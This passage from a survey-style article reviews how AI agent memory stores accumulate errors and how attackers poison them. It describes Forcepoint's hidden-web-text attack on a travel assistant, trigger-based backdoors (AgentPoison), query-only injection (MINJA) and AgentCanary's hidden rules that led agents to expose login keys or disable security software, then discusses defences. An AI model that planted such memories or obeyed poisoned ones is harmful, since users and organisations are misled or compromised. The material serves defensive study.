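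The evidence for error reproduction is only correlational. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson if agents that retrieved it succeeded at least 5 points less often than agents that didn't. For each new lesson, they traced which earlier lessons were in the agent's context during the runs that produced it. In most of the six settings, a new lesson was more likely to be flagged if any of those earlier lessons had been, by up to 55 percentage points. But a lesson about hard tasks may be flagged only because the tasks are hard, and so may a new lesson about the same tasks. The researchers don't report how many lessons were in each group.

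Errors can also return under Anti-Persistence. In the invented case, both trajectories with the changed test setting would stay in the store, and a model could recommend the setting again each time it writes temporary guidance.

### When a store corrects itself

Wrong records can also lose influence if an agent keeps adding correct ones. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers questions from a store of records and adds its answers to it, never deleting anything.

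In 220 runs that began with 90% false records, the final share of false records was usually either low or close to 100%. The researchers call a run "captured" if it ended close to 100%. An average over all the runs describes very few of them, because only 3.6% ended with between about 31% and 51% false records, compared with the 20.6% expected from an even spread.

The outcome depends on how readily the model repeats a false record. Suppose the agent reads k records before answering, and a small share f of the store is false. The chance that it sees a false record is about kf. If it repeats that record with probability γ, the chance that its new record is false is about kfγ. The false share grows when this exceeds f, which means

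γ > 1/k

With five records, for example, the false share grows if the agent repeats a falsehood more than 20% of the time. Chen and colleagues use the same threshold. In 353 of 360 runs with real facts from Wikidata, it correctly predicted whether false records would spread. When every record in a store was false, models repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best. Even a strong model can fail to recover, as all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended in capture.

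Checking some records against the truth helped most when it happened early. With the same number of checks, 20% of runs ended in capture when the checks came early and 33% or 40% with other timings, against 47% in the comparison runs. A gate that admitted answers based on their consistency made matters worse because it favoured the majority answer, which was false. The false share rose to 99.3% with every model. Labels showing where records came from made no difference unless they helped distinguish true records from false ones.

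The agent in these experiments picked records at random. When the researchers ranked records by embedding instead, the capture rate changed by 50 percentage points. Most real stores search by similarity, so the exact rates don't apply to them.

### What an admission gate keeps out

A gate is more likely to work if it can check new entries against reliable evidence. *ConsistencyGate*, by Zhang and Li (2026), describes such a gate for facts that an agent extracts from conversations and documents. A model rates how well the source supports a fact five times, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gate admits the fact if the average is at least 0.7.

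The researchers tested the gate on sets in which half the candidate facts were false. Two of the sets used real conversations with planted errors. The results with Qwen2.5-32B were:

| Source of the facts | False share of admitted facts | Correct facts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Long conversations (LoCoMo-Contam) | 34.1% | 42% |
| Shorter conversations (MSC-Contam) | 36.7% | 7% |
| Synthetic documents (MemContam) | 1.2% | 0% |

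On LoCoMo-Contam, the gate admitted 29 of the 50 correct facts and 15 of the 50 false ones. On MSC-Contam, it admitted 38 of the 41 correct facts and 22 of the 41 false ones. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, lowered the share of false facts among those admitted on LoCoMo-Contam to 19.0%, but still rejected 32% of the correct facts.

Facts in the long conversations were often implicit or spread over several messages, while the gate required explicit support. The synthetic documents stated their facts plainly, and Zhang and Li treat the 1.2% as a best case. Five ratings took about a third of a second per fact. A version with only one quick rating was 12 to 14 times as fast but did worse on the long conversations.

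For the two conversation tests, the researchers stored the correct version of each fact before presenting the false one, so the gate could check for a contradiction. A real store may not contain the correct version, and if most of its contents are false, the gate may behave more like the one in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

Lessons are harder to check than facts about people. A gate of this kind would probably admit the lesson in the invented case, because the trajectory shows that the tests passed after the agent changed the setting. The lesson is wrong about why they passed. PreAct's gate, which ran each program again, comes closer to testing whether a lesson works.

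### Lessons that go out of date

A check at entry cannot catch a lesson that is true when it is saved but becomes false later. Suppose the shop from the earlier example starts writing its dates as 2026-06-03. A note that "this shop puts the day first" would now be wrong, although its provenance and original evidence are still sound. The careful lesson applied only to dates with slashes, so the agent can see that it no longer fits.

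*DreamBench-SWE* (2026), by Singh, an independent researcher, tests whether coding agents handle such changes. Each case has three sessions on the same repository. In an early session, for example, a reviewer may require a particular marker in all future exports from one module. The task in the third session passes its hidden tests only if the agent reproduces the marker exactly. The marker is a random string that appears in neither the prompt nor the container, so the agent can't guess it or look it up there. In other cases, a new fact replaces an old one, a reviewer's preference applies to only one module, or an unreliable test is blamed on the wrong cause in an early session.

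Each kind of memory had 180 attempts at the third session:

| Memory | Passes out of 180 |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Verbatim record of earlier events | 82 |
| Typed lessons and raw records | 83 |
| Mem0, a hosted memory service, set to store text literally | 97 |

All three forms of memory did significantly better than no memory, but it's unclear from the test which was best. The system with typed lessons, which marks outdated entries, repairs contradictions and keeps the raw records, passed only one more attempt than the verbatim record. In an earlier run of the benchmark, the two passed 95 and 89 attempts, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.518). However, the benchmark's exact random strings favour literal storage, so it may undervalue summaries that preserve a lesson's meaning.

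Singh also reports that stale information had an effect in 756 of 3,780 checks, or 20%, in that earlier run. This and two other error rates may partly reflect how the benchmark constructs its cases. The rates are exactly one in five, one in six and four in seven, and all six counts behind them are multiples of 378. Individual mistakes would be unlikely to produce such regular numbers. In two of the ten kinds of case, agents without memory did too well for the test to show much benefit from memory. Singh is the sole author and also designed the system with typed lessons, so an independent replication would be valuable.

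#### Agent ageing

Staleness is one of several reasons why an agent can become less reliable while its model stays the same. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, distinguish four:

| Type of ageing | What goes wrong | How the researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Summarising drops a detail that a later task needs | Share of facts missing from the store at the last test |
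| Interference | Similar entries crowd out the right one | Drop in accuracy on facts that are still in the store |
| Revision | The agent uses an old value after a change | Share of changed values for which it gives an old version |
| Maintenance | A change to the system, such as a new model, removes knowledge | Extra loss compared with a run without the change |

One study simulated assistants, software projects and other settings over 50 to 200 sessions, using ten memory systems and six models. Agents struggled particularly with questions that depended on a series of updates, such as how many times a value had changed. Their accuracy fell as updates accumulated, even with the full history in the context, so keeping every trajectory doesn't solve staleness. When the researchers replaced the model that maintained a memory, the new model lost facts that the old one had kept, but stores that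 relied on search were almost unaffected.

Zhu and colleagues ask the same questions under three conditions to find out where an answer went wrong. The agent answers first with its normal memory, then with perfect retrieval from that memory, and finally with the relevant passages from the original history. Suppose the scores were 50%, 65% and 90%. Better retrieval could then raise the score by up to 15 points, and better writing to memory by up to another 25. The last 10 points would be lost because the model failed to use information it already had. The researchers treat these gaps as a guide to what to fix, not as an exact breakdown of the causes.

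### Skills that do harm

Even a sound solution can cause a failure when an agent applies it in the wrong place, as happened in MemDev-Bench. Fan and colleagues also cite research in which automatically generated skills introduced software faults or overrode a user's instructions.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong skill directly. They had GPT-5.5 write pairs of skills for AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. Both skills in a pair covered the same situation, but one contained a correct rule and the other an incorrect one. On 30 tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time without skills, 40% with the correct skills and 20% with the incorrect ones. It therefore completed only about one task fewer with the incorrect skills than with none. They don't report how much the results varied, and they didn't test whether the damage would grow if the agent learned from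 the resulting runs.

In another test, GPT-5.5 reviewed each new skill before a WebShop agent could store it. This raised success from 38.7% to 46.0% for an agent that relied on stored lessons. But adding the approved skills to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%. The stored skills may have conflicted with the guidance written for each task, although the test doesn't show this.

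### Matching the remedy to the failure

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Admission gate | A lesson that is wrong when it enters | Lessons that become stale later, and errors that the available evidence seems to support |
| Stated conditions | A lesson applied to the wrong task | Conditions that nobody has discovered yet |
| Expiry date | A lesson that becomes stale without anyone noticing | Wrong lessons that have not yet expired |
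| Superseding | A lesson that new evidence contradicts | Changes that no run has observed |
| Provenance | A deleted error that returns from old trajectories | Errors in the original evidence |
| Rollback | A bad round of rewriting or maintenance | Errors that were already in the older version |

Expiry dates are simple but crude. The shop's date format may stay the same for years, while a note about its stock may be wrong by the next day. Checking expired lessons before deleting any would avoid losing sound advice.

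KEEL, Fan and colleagues' system, combines several of these remedies and applies them to individual claims within a skill. A claim with incomplete evidence starts as a draft, which the agent can't see. Support from another task makes the claim provisional, and a successful later use confirms it. If there is strong evidence against a claim, KEEL hides it from the agent. A corrected version enters as a new claim with its own history, and KEEL retires the old one but keeps it on record. If a check is inconclusive, the claim's status stays the same.

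The researchers tested KEEL on 166 tasks, in which an agent could carry knowledge between related tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, KEEL raised the success rate from 44.0% without stored knowledge to 65.7%. The benchmark's own method for maintaining skills reached 53.6%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, KEEL lowered the success rate from 37.3% to 28.9%, a loss of 14 tasks. The weaker model may have misjudged the evidence when it updated the skills, misused the skills afterwards, or both. KEEL also raised the cost per task with Opus 4.6 from $0.19 to $0.80. The researchers tested KEEL without its skills and without its lessons from failures, but not without the process for retiring claims, so the gain can't be attributed to that process.

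Provenance is most useful when a developer has to remove an error completely. In the invented case, the developer could use it to find both trajectories in which the agent changed the test setting, and every lesson a model had drawn from them. The developer could then exclude those trajectories from future summaries, or attach a note that the network had caused the failure.

Rollback suits the gradual decline that Zhang and colleagues found, but the developer has to notice the decline first. One way is to save a version of the store after each round of updates and test it on a fixed set of tasks whose results never enter memory. If the score drops by more than chance would explain, the developer can restore an earlier version and add back any sound lessons written since. Any later corrections also have to be reapplied, because the old version may contain stale lessons.

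## Lessons planted by an attacker

Attackers can also plant lessons in a store, which security researchers usually call memory poisoning. Unlike a lesson that is wrong by accident, a planted lesson may have been written to pass the developer's checks.

A clean container does little to prevent this, because the reset doesn't clear the store M_{k+1} and the harness can then deliver the attacker's text to the next run. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark that traces planted text through an agent's memory, describes the attack in almost the same notation. The attacker changes a tool's result during one run but can't alter the system prompt, the user's requests or the memory software. The changed result becomes part of the trajectory T_k, so the update rule U can write it into the store and the retrieval rule R can return it in any later run.

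The text may also gain authority when it is extracted into memory. The agent has some reason to distrust it on a web page, but once extracted, it looks like something the agent learned from its own work. OpenAI's toolkit, for example, puts the memory summary in the developer prompt, together with the application's own instructions. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) planted records of apparently successful runs, and agents then imitated them, which is the experience-following that Xiong and colleagues measured.

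### What the attacker can reach

| Attacker's access | How the lesson enters the store | What the attack depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Direct write access | The attacker adds or edits a record | An insider, a stolen login or a badly protected store |
| Ordinary queries | The agent answers the attacker and stores the exchange | A store that the attacker shares with the victim |
| Content the agent reads | The agent extracts a false lesson from a web page, email, document or code repository | The agent finding the content and keeping the claim |
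| A shared skill | Someone installs a skill that contains harmful instructions or code | Trust in whoever published the skill |

In the last route, the attacker supplies the finished lesson, so the agent doesn't need to extract one. The other routes depend on how freely the agent writes to and reads from its store. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, identifies four channels through which agents write memories and nine weaknesses that let attackers use those channels. It also reports that agents designed to store and retrieve more aggressively are easier to exploit. Many of the settings that make a warm start useful therefore also make it riskier.

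### One planted lesson from start to finish

Forcepoint, a security company, demonstrated the third route on a travel assistant. The case has four stages.

1. **Storage.** During an ordinary task, the assistant reads a web page about travel disruption. Text that human visitors can't see falsely names a company as the official provider for emergency bookings. The assistant saves this as a useful fact about how the organisation arranges travel.
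2. **Dormancy.** For a month, the assistant works on other things. The lesson has nothing to do with these tasks, so it stays in the store and the assistant behaves normally.
3. **Retrieval.** The user's flight is cancelled. The request closely matches the lesson, so it reaches the assistant's context.
4. **Effect.** The assistant recommends the attacker's company. The web page appears nowhere in this run's trajectory, and the user has no obvious reason to be suspicious.

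Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) call this sleeper memory poisoning in *Hidden in Memory*. In their version, a manipulated document, web page or repository makes an assistant store a false memory about its user, and that memory can resurface in several later conversations.

GhostWriter, an attack described in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), gives some idea of how often each stage succeeds. According to Digital Trends' *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI’s memory*, agents stored about 98% of the planted memories and later acted on them about 60% of the time. If the 60% applied independently to each relevant request, the chance of at least one success in three requests would be

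0.98 × (1 − 0.4³) ≈ 0.92

Persistence matters because a stored prompt injection can succeed any time the agent retrieves it, while an ordinary one usually ends with the session. The calculation illustrates this, although real requests are not independent.

### AgentPoison and MINJA

AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, belongs in the first row of the table. According to *MemoryGraft*, it plants harmful examples in an agent's memory or knowledge base and searches for a trigger that makes the agent retrieve them whenever it appears in a user's instruction. Without the trigger, the agent should rarely retrieve them. The attack showed that a few stored records could create a hidden trigger for harmful behavior, but it assumed that the attacker could already write to the store.

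Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) described an attack called MINJA, which needs only an ordinary user's access, in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. The attacker sends queries that lead the agent to produce faulty reasoning, which the agent stores as a record of its own work. When another user later asks a related question, the agent may retrieve the record and reason in the same faulty way. Dong and colleagues reported that more than 95% of attempts to inject a record succeeded and more than 70% of attacks produced the intended wrong result on most datasets.

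Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, object that these rates come from idealised conditions, with few genuine entries in the agent's memory. They repeated the attack on an agent that answers questions about patient records and uses one memory for all hospital staff. A successful attack made the agent return data about the wrong patient. They ran the attack first with an empty memory, then with six genuine entries, two of them about the targeted patient.

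| Model | Store before the attack | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Empty | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Six genuine records | 26.67% | 6.67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Empty | 100% | 52.94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Six genuine records | 99.95% | 0% |

With GPT-4o-mini, the genuine records matched the question more closely and usually kept the planted one out of the context. Llama-3.1-8B still accepted the planted records but followed the correct examples. Doubling the attack queries from two to four made no significant difference for either model.

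The criticism is fair, but it too rests on a small test, with one pair of patients, one question and 50 variations of the attack. Some of the percentages don't correspond to 50 attempts, since 6.67% of 50 is 3.3. An attacker could also choose a patient the store holds nothing about. The safest reading is that the danger depends on what else the store contains, and that a new or sparse store is the most exposed.

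### How current models handle a poisoned store

Both of those studies used fairly weak models. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve newer models on 496 security tasks. In 104 of these, the agent started in a fresh container with an already poisoned store. A hidden rule in the store linked a plausible phrase to a harmful action, such as exposing login keys or turning off security software. The user's request looked harmless but contained the phrase.

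The researchers recorded the files, processes and network connections that each agent affected. They then used a language model to judge whether the harm had occurred, whether the agent had recognised the threat, and whether it had completed the legitimate part of the task.

| Model | Unsafe outcome | Recognised the threat | Completed the legitimate task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 87.5% | 84.6% |
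| Qwen3.6-Plus | 26.0% | 62.5% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.6% | 51.9% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.5% | 51.9% | 77.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 39.1% | 26.1% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 43.3% | 46.2% | 72.1% |
| GLM-5 | 43.5% | 30.4% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 45.2% | 38.5% | 70.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 59.6% | 19.2% | 47.1% |
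| GLM-4.7-Flash | 67.3% | 7.7% | 43.3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had an unsafe outcome in only 4 of the 104 tasks, compared with 27 for the next best model. It also completed more of the legitimate work than any other model, so it didn't avoid unsafe outcomes simply by refusing. Opus 4.6 was itself the judge, which might have biased the results in its favour. But bias alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, and the same judge gave Opus 4.6 a higher unsafe rate than GPT-5.4 on one set of direct attacks (28.3% against 21.7%).

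The figures for MiniMax-M2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro need more caution because these models may have completed far fewer runs. Their percentages can't come from 104 tasks, but they would fit totals of 23, 23 and 20 tasks, respectively.

Averaged over the twelve models, 42% of runs with a poisoned store ended unsafely, compared with 9% when the harmful instruction was in an email, web page or other outside content. The gap is consistent with agents trusting their own memory more than outside material, but the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways. In the memory tasks, the user's request mentioned something like a standard procedure, so the user seemed to endorse the stored rule.

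These tasks also leave out the planting stage. Li and colleagues tested both stages in 77 longer attacks, in which a malicious user first changed the agent's memory or had it install a harmful skill, then triggered the effect in a later session. The attacks led to an unsafe outcome 24.7% of the time with Opus 4.6, and more than half the time with seven of the twelve models. A model that resists a poisoned rule may still help store one if the request is split into pieces that look harmless.

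Skills were the weakest point. The skill tests used 110 tasks built from real, publicly available malicious skills. When the harmful instructions were visible in the skill's description, Qwen3.5-397B had an unsafe outcome in 13.7% of runs. When the same behaviour was in a script that the skill ran, the rate rose to 76.5%. An agent or developer who reads only the description could easily miss the harmful behaviour.

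The harness also affected security. Eight of the models ran in two other harnesses as well, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's overall security score differed by 15.2 points between its best and worst harness. A developer therefore can't rely on a score that a model got in someone else's system.

### Spread and delay

A planted lesson can affect people who never had contact with the attacker. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco researcher Idan Habler describes MemoryTrap, an attack on the memory of the coding agent Claude Code. The attack reached the persistent memory and other places from which the agent takes trusted instructions, so it could influence later sessions. Cisco has disclosed the weakness, and a fix is in place.

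Habler explains how a single poisoned memory could then spread. Another user's session may load it from a shared store, or the agent may pass it to a subagent, a helper that works on part of the task. If the subagent saves its results, the false claim may enter a second store as that agent's own finding. He calls this mixing of trusted and untrusted material "trust laundering". In the interview, he gives no measurements of how far a poisoned memory spread.

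Such attacks are hard to find by testing because their effects can be delayed. In an article that Stuff reprinted from The Conversation, a computer scientist at the University of Regina describes research with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary on 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks. The attacks were of four kinds: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Checks that judged each step separately could miss backdoors and slow drift until the effects appeared in later interactions.

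Some attacks also looked less worrying at one stage than at the stage before, but then succeeded. A tester who saw the apparent improvement might have stopped there. The researchers recommend judging the whole sequence of interactions. The article shows that step-by-step checks can miss attacks, but doesn't say how often they do.

Even without an attacker, one test may be a poor guide to how an agent will behave later. *Remembering More, Risking More* studied eight memory designs and found that the same agent's safety changed substantially as its memory filled up. A developer who tests an agent with an empty memory is therefore not testing the agent that users will have after a few months.

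### Demonstrations and real attacks

Almost all of this evidence comes from researchers attacking their own test systems. O'Flaherty reported in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (November 2026) that attackers were not yet using the technique widely and that most examples came from researchers. The experiments can show what an attacker could do, but not how often real attacks happen.

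There are signs of activity outside the laboratory. The skills in AgentCanary were real and publicly available, although this doesn't show how many people installed them. *MemoryDojo* cites a Microsoft report from February 2026 about manipulating AI memory "for profit", which suggests that some companies may already be trying to plant favourable claims. Such claims could be hard to count because, as in the travel example, the victim sees what looks like an ordinary recommendation. A lack of reported cases is therefore less reassuring than it would be for an attack that causes visible damage.

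### What the defences stop and cost

| Defence | What it can stop | What can get past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels | Outside claims that pass as the agent's own experience | False claims from a source the agent trusts | Record-keeping, and the loss of some sound lessons |
| Separating facts from instructions | Planted rules and commands | False facts | The loss of useful procedures |
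| Quarantine | Lessons that look risky on arrival | Lessons that look harmless until a later task | Delay, and work to clear the queue |
| Narrow sharing | Spread to other users, agents and projects | Harm to whoever uses the affected store | Less benefit from other people's runs |
| Human review | Claims that the reviewer knows are false | Plausible claims that the reviewer can't check | The reviewer's time |

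Admission gates designed to catch honest errors are a poor defense against planted lessons, because they check whether a lesson's source supports it. In the travel example, the attacker wrote the web page, so it fully supports the false claim.

Source labels at least record that the claim came from an unfamiliar website. Forcepoint proposes storing each memory with its origin, whether a user has confirmed it, and a risk score. The score would rise if a memory contained instructions for future behaviour or introduced an unknown supplier, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. Memories about payments or security contacts would get extra weight whatever their source. If a new memory contradicted an old one, the system would hold the new one until the user confirmed it.

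Trust scores are hard to tune. Sunil and colleagues found that a filter with a strict threshold could reject every new memory, while one with a loose threshold missed subtle attacks. TechRadar also notes that a score doesn't change how the agent treats a memory that gets through. A label has to affect what the agent may do with the lesson. For example, it could stop the agent from sending money to an account the agent knows only from a web page.

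#### Facts without instructions

*AI Agent Memory Poisoning*, a December 2026 article by the consultancy Convective, recommends that stored notes contain facts and never rules, and that the harness reload the real instructions from a trusted source. This would block the hidden rules in AgentCanary's memory tasks if something could reliably tell a rule from a fact. It wouldn't block Forcepoint's attack, which planted a false fact about a booking company.

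The rule also makes warm starts less useful, because many of the most useful lessons are procedures, such as loading the shop's dates with the day first or running a targeted test before the full suite. Rewriting them as observations ("the count matched the summary when the day came first") would preserve some of their value, but a skill file or a stored program is an instruction. Developers who want to keep skills need another way to decide whom to trust, and AgentCanary's results suggest that they should inspect a skill's scripts as well as its description.

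#### Checks on arrival and at retrieval

Under Forcepoint's scheme, described in IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?*, the system could reject a risky memory, quarantine it, mark it as untrusted or ask the user about it. All of these options depend on noticing the risk when the memory arrives. *MemPoison* (Gao et al., 2026) shows that this isn't always possible, because some records look harmless on their own but become harmful when the agent retrieves them together or when a later task contains a trigger.

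A second check at retrieval can cover the combination of memories and the task they will be used for. AM-Sentry, the defence presented with the GhostWriter attack, has both a policy on what the agent saves and a screen on what it retrieves. *When Agents Remember Too Much* reports that AM-Sentry greatly reduced the attack's success while preserving the agent's usefulness. The same researchers designed the attack and the defence, so an attacker who knows about the screen may succeed more often.

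General-purpose security software has helped less. Li and colleagues added three open-source defences to agents with five different models. Two of the defences typically raised the overall score by about 2 to 8 points, and the third made almost no difference. Shield, one of the better two, cut GLM-5's unsafe outcomes on a set of attacks through outside content from 9.4% to 5.0%, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 96.1% to 85.1%. Many businesses would find that trade worthwhile only if the unsafe outcomes it prevented were serious.

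A developer can also deliver fewer lessons to each run, which limits exposure but gives up some of the gain. *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) separately varied how memories were written, managed and retrieved across 11 models. Usefulness and risk were linked at retrieval, but some ways of managing the store could partly separate them. This suggests that developers can improve safety with less loss of usefulness by changing how they maintain a store than by changing how much the agent reads from it.

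#### Limiting the spread and cleaning up

Narrow sharing can help even when nobody recognises an attack. A developer can give each customer or project its own store, and make shared stores read-only so that an agent processing untrusted material can't change them. Habler recommends scanning memories whenever one agent passes them to another, and keeping system instructions separate from anything users can edit. However, with separate stores, a lesson learned by one user no longer helps the rest. Smaller stores also contain fewer genuine records, which may make each planted one more prominent, as in Sunil and colleagues' test with an empty store.

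Human review makes most sense for shared stores and for lessons about money, access or security, where one false entry could do a lot of damage. TechRadar advises people to read their assistant's saved memories occasionally but doubts that many will. Even a careful reader might accept the name of a plausible booking company. Checking the name against the organisation's own records would take longer but would not rely on the attacker's page.

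If an attack gets through, the developer has to find the lesson responsible. *DriftGuard* (2026) gives the example of an airline booking in which one retrieved memory looks suspicious but is harmless, while another looks normal but redirects the payment. Deleting the suspicious one would not stop the redirection. The developer could repeat the run, removing a different memory each time, but with K memories this takes K extra runs. This method can also miss a claim that the attacker planted twice, because removing either copy leaves the other in place.

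With a record of where each lesson came from, the developer can narrow the search to lessons from the same page or user. The developer also has to keep the original trajectory out of future summaries, as with an honest error.
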